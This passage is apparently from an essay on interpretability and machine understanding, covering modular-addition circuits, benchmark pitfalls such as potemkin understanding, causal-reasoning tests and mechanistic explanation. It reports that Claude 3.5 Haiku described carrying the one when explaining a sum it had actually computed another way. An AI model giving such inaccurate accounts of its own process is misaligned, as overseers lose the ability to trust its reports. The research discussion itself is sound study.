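Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Clock and the Pizza* whether similar networks would find the same method. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and varied their attention, the mechanism that controls how much a network draws on each part of its input. They concluded that networks with ordinary attention mostly used the method just described, which they call the Clock. When they made attention the same for every input, most of the networks that arranged numbers in circles used another method, the Pizza.

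The Pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 8 + 8 all give 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 2 and 8, so the line identifies the answer. But 5 + 11 also gives 4, and because 5 and 11 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the clock. The lines for all the answers meet there, so the midpoint doesn't identify the answer. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One of the Pizza networks was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

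Many networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed the difference between Clocks and Pizzas in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the supposed Clock had the same flat disc of midpoints as the Pizza. They also compared hundreds of newly trained networks and found the two types almost indistinguishable. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their representations first, had a doughnut-shaped surface instead, but the disc is a simple projection of that surface.

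McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number on a 12-hour clock leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4, it must be 10. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on that circle, and the overlap between groups gives the answer.

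The reanalysis of the published networks is good evidence that Zhong and colleagues exaggerated the difference. But whether two networks use "the same method" also depends on how detailed the description of the method is. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. At the most general level, all the networks "add correctly", and so does a person who counts hours on a clock face. Finding that networks share a method is informative only if the shared description also lets us predict something beyond correct addition, such as which sums a network will get wrong when someone removes one of its circles.

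Generalising from addition is also risky. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) replicated the result for 113 in *A Toy Model of Universality* and proposed that networks use a similar method for other tasks, including combining permutations (reorderings of a list). McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found a different method. Researchers disagreed about how even these small networks worked.

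### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic from human text, but they don't necessarily use human methods. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The paper found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for instance, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

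When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and we carry the 1. Its training text contains many explanations of that method, so it could learn to explain addition separately from learning to add. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it got the answer. But people also sometimes explain a quick mental calculation by the method they learned at school, whether or not they used it.

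This is a difference in method more than in concepts. Last digits and rough estimates are familiar from everyday arithmetic, so a person can understand Claude's method once someone explains it. Dismissing the method only because it is unfamiliar would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. A person could still reasonably prefer the school method for large numbers if the parallel paths proved less reliable there.

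### Learning a machine's concepts

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test of whether people and machines converge, because it learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Nanda and colleagues, found that AlphaZero quickly learned many human chess concepts and reinvented human opening theory. Chess players and AlphaZero seem to have arrived at some of the same ideas independently, presumably because the rules of chess make those ideas useful.

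AlphaZero also seems to have learned things about chess that people don't know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract new concepts from it, along with chess positions that illustrate them, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Four top grandmasters took part in the study, and all of them got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that some of AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people currently know, but that people can grasp it.

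With only four participants, the study can show that such learning is possible, but not how common it is. Some of the improvement might have come from practice with unusual positions. Finding better moves also doesn't prove that a grandmaster represents a concept as AlphaZero does, though a chess player may only care about being able to use it. And a concept that grandmasters can learn from examples may be too hard for casual players.

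Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts and should use new words to communicate. People would use some of these words to teach machines human concepts and others to name concepts that machines already have. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but still convey precise information. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes them more varied.

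Both examples involve ideas that people already had, so they are better evidence that people can control a model with new words than that people can learn its concepts. A user may also find that a word improves a model's answers without knowing which of the model's concepts it stands for, just as a driver can press a button marked "ESP" without knowing what it does. To understand the concept, the user would need to know what difference it makes in new cases.

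### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

Could a network have concepts that nobody could ever translate? The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. He assumed that anyone with a conceptual scheme, a way of describing the world, has a language in which to express it. His argument can be put like this:

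1. If an alien scheme succeeds in describing the world, many of the sentences that express it are true.
2. A completely untranslatable scheme would therefore consist largely of true sentences that we cannot translate.
3. But we understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true only by way of translation. "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" translates the German.
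4. So we have no clear idea of what it would mean for a scheme to be true but completely untranslatable.

Davidson thought that partial differences are also harder to identify than they seem, because we can recognise a disagreement only against a background of agreement. Suppose a researcher decides that an activation stands for air pressure, then finds that almost everything the network does with it would be a mistake if it did. The best conclusion is probably that the activation stands for something else, not that the network has strange beliefs about air pressure.

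Thomas Nagel objected to this argument. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could use the same reasoning to conclude that they can express every truth, and they would be wrong, because they could never understand the theory of relativity. A defender of Davidson could reply that relativity is about times and distances, which a nine-year-old understands to some extent, so the theory isn't *completely* untranslatable. With this reply, the defender keeps Davidson's conclusion but accepts that a particular mind may be unable to grasp particular concepts.

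Davidson was writing about speakers with beliefs, and a network's activations aren't sentences, but his argument still applies to the claim that a network understands a causal system in terms wholly unlike ours. To test that claim, someone has to have the network predict what would happen if, for example, a valve closed, and compare the prediction with what does happen. The test is about valves and pressures, so at least the network's inputs and outputs must translate into human terms. A network could pass even if we couldn't interpret its intermediate variables. But if nothing in the network could be translated, we couldn't have the best possible evidence that it understands the system.

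### Too long to learn

A concept can be translatable in principle and still take too much time or effort for a person to learn. Translating q takes one line, but suppose a weather program relies on a variable whose shortest English definition is 10 billion words long. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 76 years to finish it. Every sentence of the definition might be clear, so Davidson's argument gives no reason to think that such a variable is impossible.

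This variable fails a human-relative account that requires concepts people can use in practice, just as an untranslatable one would. It can satisfy a model-relative account if the program uses it to answer questions about the weather correctly. The two accounts can therefore conflict even if every concept is translatable in principle.

The length of a definition is only a rough guide to how hard a concept is to learn. People learn to recognise faces without reading any definition, and the grandmasters learned from example positions. A short translation can also be very hard to use. "The encrypted temperature" may completely describe a program's variable, but it doesn't help anyone without the key. The proof about natural latents similarly shows that one variable determines another, but not how long it takes to calculate one from the other. Anyone who wants to use a model's knowledge to check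 its decisions needs a translation that is both correct and practical to compute.

What people can manage depends on their tools and on who is supposed to understand. A hundred meteorologists could divide the 10 billion words between them and finish reading in about nine months, but each would know at most a hundredth of the definition.

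## How the choice of account changes tests of language models

If networks can use concepts and methods that people don't, a test written for people can mislead researchers. A model may fail for a reason that wouldn't make a person fail, or pass without having what a person would need to pass. To correct for either mistake, researchers have to decide what the test is supposed to show.

### Failing for the wrong reason

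Millière and Rathkopf (*Computational Linguistics*, March 2026) think researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance in only one direction. Researchers often suspect that a model with a high score lacks competence, but they seldom ask whether a model with a low score has it. Millière and Rathkopf call this bias *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack the ability.

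An auxiliary factor affects performance without being part of the ability being tested. For example, to test whether an animal recognises itself, researchers mark its body and give it a mirror. An animal that ignores the mark may recognise itself but not care about the mark.

Hu and Frank found a side demand of this kind in tests of grammar. They tested whether models distinguish "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". One method is to show a model both sentences and ask which is better. The other is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. Models often did better on the second. Following the rules of grammar doesn't require being able to make explicit judgements about sentences, so the question adds a demand unrelated to grammar.

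Testers could use the second method for causal questions too. They could give a model a story in which one switch controls a lamp and a fan, and someone unscrews the bulb. They could then compare the probabilities the model assigns to "the fan keeps running" and "the fan stops". But a model may assign a sentence a higher probability only because its wording is common, so testers would need a second story in which the fan does stop, to see whether the order reverses.

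Unequal preparation caused a different problem in a study by Lakretz and colleagues, which tested people and models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where the verb must agree with a distant noun. People did better, but Lampinen noticed that they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. With a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The models may have learned something from the examples, so this result doesn't prove that they already had the ability. But the people may have learned something from their training too, so a fair comparison should either prepare both groups or prepare neither.

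### A dispute about counting

The third case is still in dispute. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy. In one kind, abc changes to abd, and the solver must change pqrs in the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then invented new alphabets by reordering the letters or replacing them with symbols. Suppose the alphabet runs k, a, t, m, e. If "kat" changes to "kam", then "atm" should change to "ate", because the last letter moves one place along. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people solved these puzzles about as well as the originals, but the GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies.

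Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting places in a list, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people have to keep track of places too, and argue that a demand that is trivial for people may not be trivial for a model. Keeping track may be easier for people because they can look back at the printed alphabet. The key question is whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts.

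A tester could partly answer this by asking the model which letter comes after m. If it answers "e" but still can't complete the analogy, counting probably isn't the problem. If it can't name the next letter, its failure at the puzzle is little evidence about its ability to reason by analogy.

Tests like this are important because someone could otherwise blame every failure on a side demand. Anyone who makes that excuse should also predict that the model will succeed once testers remove the demand. For causal systems, it can also be unclear what counts as a side demand. Following an effect through a chain of 20 variables requires keeping one's place in the chain, which one person may consider bookkeeping and another may consider part of understanding a long chain. An ability account has to specify which it is before the test.

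Too little computation can also hide an ability. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after only a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Nobody had retrained it, so the first answer was poor evidence that it couldn't solve the problem.

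Two processes inside a model can also interfere with each other. The network that learned to add on a circle had already developed its general method while memorised answers were still spoiling its results on new sums. Its score improved once further training had removed those memorised answers. Under an internal-model account, the network could have counted as having some understanding of addition before its test score improved.

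### Unfamiliar methods

The second bias is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. The obvious defence is that human cognition is the only standard available.

Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a guide to what to look for in models, but not as the standard for judging them. They recommend comparing human and model methods at the level of algorithms, because a definition that mentioned how brains physically implement an ability would exclude silicon computers regardless of what experiments showed. They also expect researchers to start by looking for human abilities, discover how models work, and revise their list of abilities to fit. The revised list might eventually explain the strengths and weaknesses of machines better than human categories do.

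But an unfamiliar method can also be a worse one. Mitchell's group tested models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The models received the colours as numbers. When they produced the correct grid, they also stated a correct rule that the puzzle's designers intended only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules used the numbers that stood for colours. Such a rule can match every example and then fail when the colours are numbered differently.

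Renumbering the colours would therefore be a fair test of these rules. A model would fail only if its rule broke when something irrelevant changed, not because it was unlike a person. A mechanistic chauvinist would skip this test and count the model's difference from people as a failure in itself.

### Passing without understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) worry that a model's successful answers can give an illusion of understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, they call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

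The argument begins with why exams work for people. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, but a small sample can be enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example reveals the mistake.

To make this precise, let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each item in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of items, S, for which

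if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets the keystone right must have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but its interpretation differs from f* elsewhere.

Suppose that people either understand the difference between measuring and causing or don't understand it at all. The question "Does pushing a barometer's needle down bring a storm?" would then be a keystone. A model might answer "no" because its training data included many textbook passages about barometers, but then answer that dipping a thermometer in hot tea warms the day. By assumption, no person would give both answers.

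Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, equals F_h, the set that people might have. This result doesn't establish their further claim that human exams are valid only if models misunderstand as people do. An exam could still work for models with misunderstandings that no person has, if each of these led to at least one wrong answer.

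### How often models failed

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
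| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill a gap so that a poem becomes a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two numeric entries differ because the researchers doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1. The conference proceedings version of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper gives an overall classification rate of 0.44, which is probably a mistake because it is lower than the rate for any of the seven models.

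GPT-4o explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem by putting "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it answered that they don't. It also stated correctly that the lengths of any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but couldn't give a valid third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although any length between 5 and 9 would work.

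Another test measured whether a model's answers were consistent. The model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later had to classify it. Overall, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time, a score of 0.22 after doubling. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and below 2% for o3-mini, which works through problems in writing before it answers.

In another test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers. Claude once correctly answered that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, since a model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. This assumes that every conflict reveals a misunderstanding of the concept, but some could come from carelessness or an ambiguous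 question.

### Whether people would do better

The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the study had no human comparison group. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If many people would fail the same tasks after giving a correct definition, then a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and the failures don't show that models misunderstand in nonhuman ways. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understand the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and the rhyme example supports this. But the relevant comparison is with people who can *define* the concepts, and only testing them would show how often they fail.

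The post also objects that the doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to interpret. Readers can indeed easily mistake 0.55 for an error rate. But the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, and the paper describes doubling only for classification, so the post's corrected figures of 20% for generating and editing are probably too low.

Mancoridis and colleagues did try harder keystones. They required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, then counted a model as understanding a concept if it answered ten further questions correctly. The share of cases that met this standard rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications, which they call a modest gain. But the standard is strict, because someone who gets each question right 85% of the time will answer all ten correctly only about one time in five.

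Another objection, suggested by Millière and Rathkopf's first bias, is that models read tokens rather than sounds, so rhymes and syllables may be much harder for them than for people. This might explain some wrong haikus, but not why GPT-4o chose "soft" and then recognised that it didn't rhyme with "out". If GPT-4o chose the word too quickly, models that reason in writing before they answer should do better. DeepSeek-R1 reasons this way, but its potemkin rate was about the same as DeepSeek-V3's for generating (0.39 and 0.38) and higher for editing (0.52 and 0.36).

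More recent evidence comes from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares models' accuracy on explicit questions about people's minds with that on questions that require applying the answers. On one benchmark the gap ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, so it was sometimes absent. Adding examples to the prompt raised a Qwen model's accuracy on multi-step questions from 38.0% to 66.5%. At least part of that failure seems to have been recoverable, which fits auxiliary oversight better than a complete lack of competence.

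### One inference, two objections

When a person passes or fails an exam, we draw conclusions about what that person understands. Mancoridis and colleagues doubt that we can draw the same conclusions when a model passes, and Millière and Rathkopf doubt that we can when a model fails. Both object to assuming, without checking, that scores reflect understanding in the same way for models as for people. Both objections could apply to the same model on the same test. For example, a model might recite the definition of a haiku without being able to recognise one, and also fail a question about haikus that it could have answered with more time.

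The potemkin argument is not mechanistic chauvinism either, because a potemkin has to include a wrong answer. Mancoridis and colleagues define interpretations by their verdicts and not by how someone reaches them, so their definition is an ability account. Under it, a model that reached all the right answers by a very strange method would have the correct interpretation. Their test of whether a model's answers are consistent with each other is also relevant to internal-model accounts. If a single representation of rhyme had controlled both of GPT-4o's answers, the answers should have agreed.

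### Tests of causal reasoning

Early tests of causal reasoning mostly had one correct answer per question. CLadder, released by Jin and colleagues in 2023, has 10,000 questions that give the base rates and the strengths of causes and ask for a result. Dettki, Lake and colleagues write in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) that answering them takes a college course in statistics and a pen and paper. CLadder therefore tests whether a model can apply the rules of probability to a fully described causal structure.

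Corr2Cause tests whether language models can tell which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. Suppose there are no hidden causes or loops. If A and C are both correlated with B but not with each other, they must both cause B. But if A and C are correlated and become independent once we know B, the causal chain could run through B in either direction, or B could cause both. The correct answer in that case is that "A causes B" doesn't follow.

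*CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models understand causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. It used four criteria in place of a definition of understanding: a model that understands should beat random guessing, answer equally well whatever the type of question, use definitions correctly, and do no better on a task than on the simpler tasks it depends on. The benchmark has 2,808 questions on 20 tasks. GPT-4 got 60.5% right, and five other models got around 40%. All six models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

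The fourth criterion is the most debatable. Most of the models often did better on a task than on its supposed prerequisite. This might show that their knowledge is disorganised, but it might also show that they can skip steps that a student learning from a textbook has to master first. The criterion is fair only if the task can't be solved without the prerequisite.

The graphs in CLEAR consist of letters and arrows that don't represent any real system. A model could become excellent at finding paths through them and still not know what would happen if someone closed a valve in a heating system. CLEAR therefore tests whether a model understands the notation, and success is only weak evidence that it understands heating systems or the economy.

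### Like a human, or correct

Suppose people answer ten yes-or-no questions and get the last three wrong. A model that gets all ten right agrees with people on seven. A second model that copies every human mistake agrees on ten but gets only seven right. A third model that gets only the first three questions wrong also gets seven right, but it agrees with people on only four. The second and third models are equally accurate, but the second answers much more like people do.

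Dettki, Lake and colleagues measured both things. They reused an experiment in which 48 undergraduates had judged probabilities in a system with two independent causes of one effect. In one version, city life and a lack of interest in religion both increased social mobility. As a simpler example, suppose a heater and a washing machine are each on half the time, independently, and each tends to make an electricity meter spin fast. If the meter is spinning fast and we learn that the washing machine is on, we should become less confident that the heater is on (an inference called explaining away), because the washing machine may account for the speed.

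How much less confident we should be depends on what else we assume. Let m be the chance that an appliance speeds up the meter and b the chance that something unmentioned does. With n appliances on,

P(fast) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ

If m is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the chance that the heater is on falls from 89% when the washing machine is off to 54% when it is on. If m is 0.6 and b is 0.4, it falls only from 66% to 54%. The undergraduates weren't told m or b, so their questions had no single correct numerical answer. Dettki, Lake and colleagues looked for the values that best fitted each person's or model's answers and measured how close the fit was.

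| | Correlation with people's answers | Correlation with best-fitting causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| People | – | 0.78 |

Two of the models gave answers that fit a causal model better than people's answers did. The second column measures whether answers are consistent with *some* causal model of the right shape, not whether they are true, so someone who wrongly assumed that a heater always speeds up the meter could still score highly.

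The students and the models also worked under different conditions. The students first learned about the system and took a test on it, and they could see a diagram throughout. The models got everything in a single prompt. The students answered using a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models. People tend to explain away too little. When they know the effect occurred and learn that one cause is present, they lower their estimate of the other cause's probability by only about 10 percentage points. They also tend to think one cause makes the other more likely when they know nothing about the effect, even though the instructions describe the causes as independent. Most models explained away much more than people and treated the causes as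 independent.

The first human tendency may not be a mistake, because someone who thinks many unmentioned things speed up the meter should explain away only a little, as the second pair of values for m and b shows. Dettki, Wu and Rehder found that people seem to allow for unmentioned causes, while most models treat the stated causes as nearly sufficient. They warn that the models' approach may fail in real situations, where unmentioned causes are common. The second tendency is harder to defend, because no values of m and b make independent causes predict each other.

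To see whether the models relied on familiar facts, the researchers replaced variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" and added irrelevant sentences. The irrelevant text made many models' answers less consistent, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored consistency. When the researchers fitted a causal model to ten of the questions, it often predicted a language model's answer to the eleventh. This is evidence that a compact structure underlies the answers, though it doesn't show what form the structure takes inside the network.

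By contrast, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models tended to make similar errors. It gave a different causal reasoning task to 142 people and 46 models. People were right 71% of the time, and seemingly arbitrary changes in the wording affected both people and models. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model could share people's difficulty with certain wordings without sharing their habits in reasoning about independent causes. There is therefore no general answer to whether models are human-like, and a study can only show in which respects they are.

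People need these scores for different purposes. A company that wants to predict how customers will react to a warning label needs a human-like model, while a doctor needs a correct one. If models made errors similar to people's, human exams would also be more informative about models, because F_l would be closer to F_h. But an account can require a model to have human concepts without requiring it to make human mistakes.

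### One causal graph in three forms

Chen and colleagues, whose *Machine understanding* introduced LOOK-UP and EQUATION, propose five steps for evaluating a claim that a system understands something:

1. Specify the system.
2. Specify the target.
3. Choose a notion of understanding, including any requirement about the system's history or experiences.
4. Check that the evidence is of the right kind for that notion, and narrow the claim if the evidence doesn't cover all of it.
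5. State whether the system understands the target.

To apply the two accounts, suppose the system is one version of a language model that is allowed to write out its reasoning but has no other tools. If it had a Python interpreter, it could run a program to find the answers, and the claim of understanding would be about the model and the interpreter together.

The target is a small house. A cold night turns on the heater and puts frost on the window. The meter spins fast if the heater or the washing machine is on. Testers can present the house as a story, as a table of experimental results, or as three lines of code:

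heater = cold_night
frost = cold_night
meter_fast = heater or washing_machine

The night is cold or mild and the washing machine is on or off, which gives four starting situations. An experimenter can also force the heater, the frost or the meter on or off, for example by scraping the window. The table lists all 28 cases in which she forces at most one of these. The test is to predict what happens to the third in each of the 48 cases where she forces two.

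The table is harder than the other forms because it doesn't state the rules. It also can't exclude a strange rule that applies only when someone forces the heater and the frost together, so it partly tests whether the reader chooses the simplest rule that fits.

For the third step, the testers might consider both an ability account and an internal-model account. The ability account requires the model to predict the new cases correctly. The internal-model account also requires it to have internal states that represent parts of the house, and to use them to reach its answers. Neither account requires the model to have ever felt cold, though someone who thinks understanding requires experience could add that requirement at this step.

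People should take the test too. They and the model need the same explanation of "forcing" and the same practice questions about a different system, with feedback. People should be able to take notes, since the model can write out its steps, and both should have the description in front of them while they answer. Testers can repeat everything with random strings as names, in case the participants rely on what they know about houses.

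The overall score can hide an important mistake. Someone who thinks that frost and the heater always go together will expect the heater to turn off when the experimenter scrapes the window. This mistake affects only 16 of the 48 questions, so they will still get the other 32 right. Testers should report those 16 separately.

To check the model's internals, researchers look for activations that represent the heater being on and copy them into a run in which it is off. If the washing machine is also off, this should change the model's answer about the meter but not its answer about the frost. Researchers should repeat the check with new names and on an untrained network. If the same activations produce this result in both the story and the code, this is good evidence that the model has one representation of the house, rather than only representations of two kinds of text. Researchers can't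 run this check without access to a model's activations, so a claim about the internal model of such a system can have only indirect support.

| Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 48 new cases in all three forms | Ability accounts directly, and internal-model accounts indirectly |
| Correct answers for the story and code but not the table | Ability accounts, for the narrower ability to apply rules that someone has stated |
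| Copied "heater" activations change the meter but not the frost | Internal-model accounts |
| Correct answers, but internal variables that match no human concept | Human-relative accounts that require human concepts, which the model fails; model-relative accounts can still credit it |
| The same mistakes as people | How much human exams reveal about the model |

Suppose the model gets 47 questions right with the story, 48 with the code and 33 with the table. At the fourth step, the testers would have to give up the claim that the model understands causal systems in general. Its score on the table is about what it would get by assuming that frost and the heater always go together. They could still say, on an ability account, that the model can predict the effects of combined interventions on a small system when it is told the rules.

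## Whom an explanation of a language model is for

Researchers who copy "heater" activations from one run of a language model into another may want to know whether the model understands a house. They may also want to understand the model itself, which makes it the target system. Their explanation then needs a reader, such as a customer, an engineer, another language model or a program that checks proofs. The choice of reader affects what makes the explanation good and how much of it a person can check.

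### Predicting what a model will do

The classic definition of interpretability is human-relative. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined it as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They proposed testing explanations on people doing real tasks, on people doing simplified tasks, or without people, using a formal proxy such as model size.

A year earlier, Zachary Lipton had complained that researchers used the word "interpretability" for several things. One was simulatability, which in his strict sense means that a person can take a model's input and parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. He pointed out that a small neural network could be more transparent by this standard than a very deep decision tree. No large language model comes close to meeting this standard. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly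 one multiplication per parameter for each token, so someone doing one multiplication a second would need about 250 years to produce one token.

Researchers now often use the word in a weaker sense, for whether an explanation helps its reader predict the model:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a language model marks a company's emails as urgent or not urgent. An office worker looks at 100 new emails and correctly predicts the model's decision on 70. She then reads the explanation "It marks emails that mention a deadline" and correctly predicts 88 out of another 100, a gain of 18 percentage points. The test has to use new emails because an explanation of one decision can reveal that decision.

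This test can expose explanations that only sound good. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Yanda Chen and colleagues used such cases in 2023 and found that language models' explanations often led to wrong predictions of the models' answers to related questions. Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to better predictions. In a 2020 study of other kinds of models, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

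The office worker can check a prediction without access to the model's activations. But a good score doesn't show the explanation is true. The model might instead respond to the word "Friday", which happens to appear in most emails about deadlines. The score also depends on the reader. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, it reflects the information this reader can use, so a list of 400 exceptions might help a program a lot but barely help the office worker.

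### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Mechanistic interpretability looks for explanations in the model's internal computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for such an explanation:

1. *Model-level:* it explains the network itself, not the whole product, which may also include search tools, hidden instructions and a rule for choosing the next token.
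2. *Ontic:* it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
3. *Causal-mechanistic:* it follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.
4. *Falsifiable:* it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

None of these conditions involves a human reader. The explanation "It marks emails that mention a deadline" is falsifiable, but it isn't mechanistic, because it leaves out everything the model computes between the email and the decision. A mechanistic explanation would identify the activations that represent a deadline and trace how later layers use them.

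Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. When Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, its description was behaviourally faithful, since that method does give 95, but not explanatorily faithful, because Claude had reached 95 in a different way.

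A person can check an explanation's steps by changing the network's activations and watching what happens. This requires a mapping from activations to steps, and an arbitrary mapping can make almost any explanation fit. A printout of every calculation in the network would match it perfectly but help nobody understand it, so explanatory faithfulness can't be the only aim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they explain.

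Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation of a model is relative to the interpreter, because it depends on which concepts the interpreter already has and what the explanation is for. An engineer who only wants the model to mark fewer emails can use a rough explanation, while someone who has to guarantee that it never misses a fire warning needs a precise one. Faithfulness also depends on how close a match someone demands and how they measure it, but once they have stated both, whether the explanation matches the network no longer depends on who reads it.

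The model-level condition also limits what such an explanation can cover. If the email program uses a calendar and two other language models to reach a decision, a perfect account of one network may leave out the reason for that decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare systems made of several models to markets and flocks of birds, which can be hard to understand by studying their members one at a time.

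### Concepts that nobody can learn

An explanation for people also has to use concepts that people can grasp. Some concepts that a machine uses but people don't understand might become understandable with effort, as some of AlphaZero's did for the four grandmasters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones that would remain incomprehensible *alien concepts*. If a model relied heavily on alien concepts, people could not understand it however much they studied its internals.

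Mechanistic interpretability depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both versions as conjectures, without arguing that either is true, and leave it to others to define the class of systems.

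They hope for a principle like the theorem that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But simulation is too weak a standard for this purpose. With enough paper and time, a person could do all of a language model's calculations by hand, as Searle imagined doing with a program, and still have no idea why the model gave a particular answer. A useful principle would have to specify what a person must be able to do beyond following the steps.

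"Most" also needs a measure. Suppose an explanation accounts for 99.9% of the email model's decisions, and in the other 0.1% the model forwards passwords to a stranger. The explanation scores well if we count decisions, but it leaves out the behaviour the company most needs to know about.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the worry that faithful explanations will become too complex to be useful. It points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on studying. This is a good reason to try, since researchers can repeat any experiment on a network exactly. But easy experiments don't make the resulting explanation shorter. If a variable takes 10 billion words to define, its definition stays that long even when anyone can inspect the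 network.

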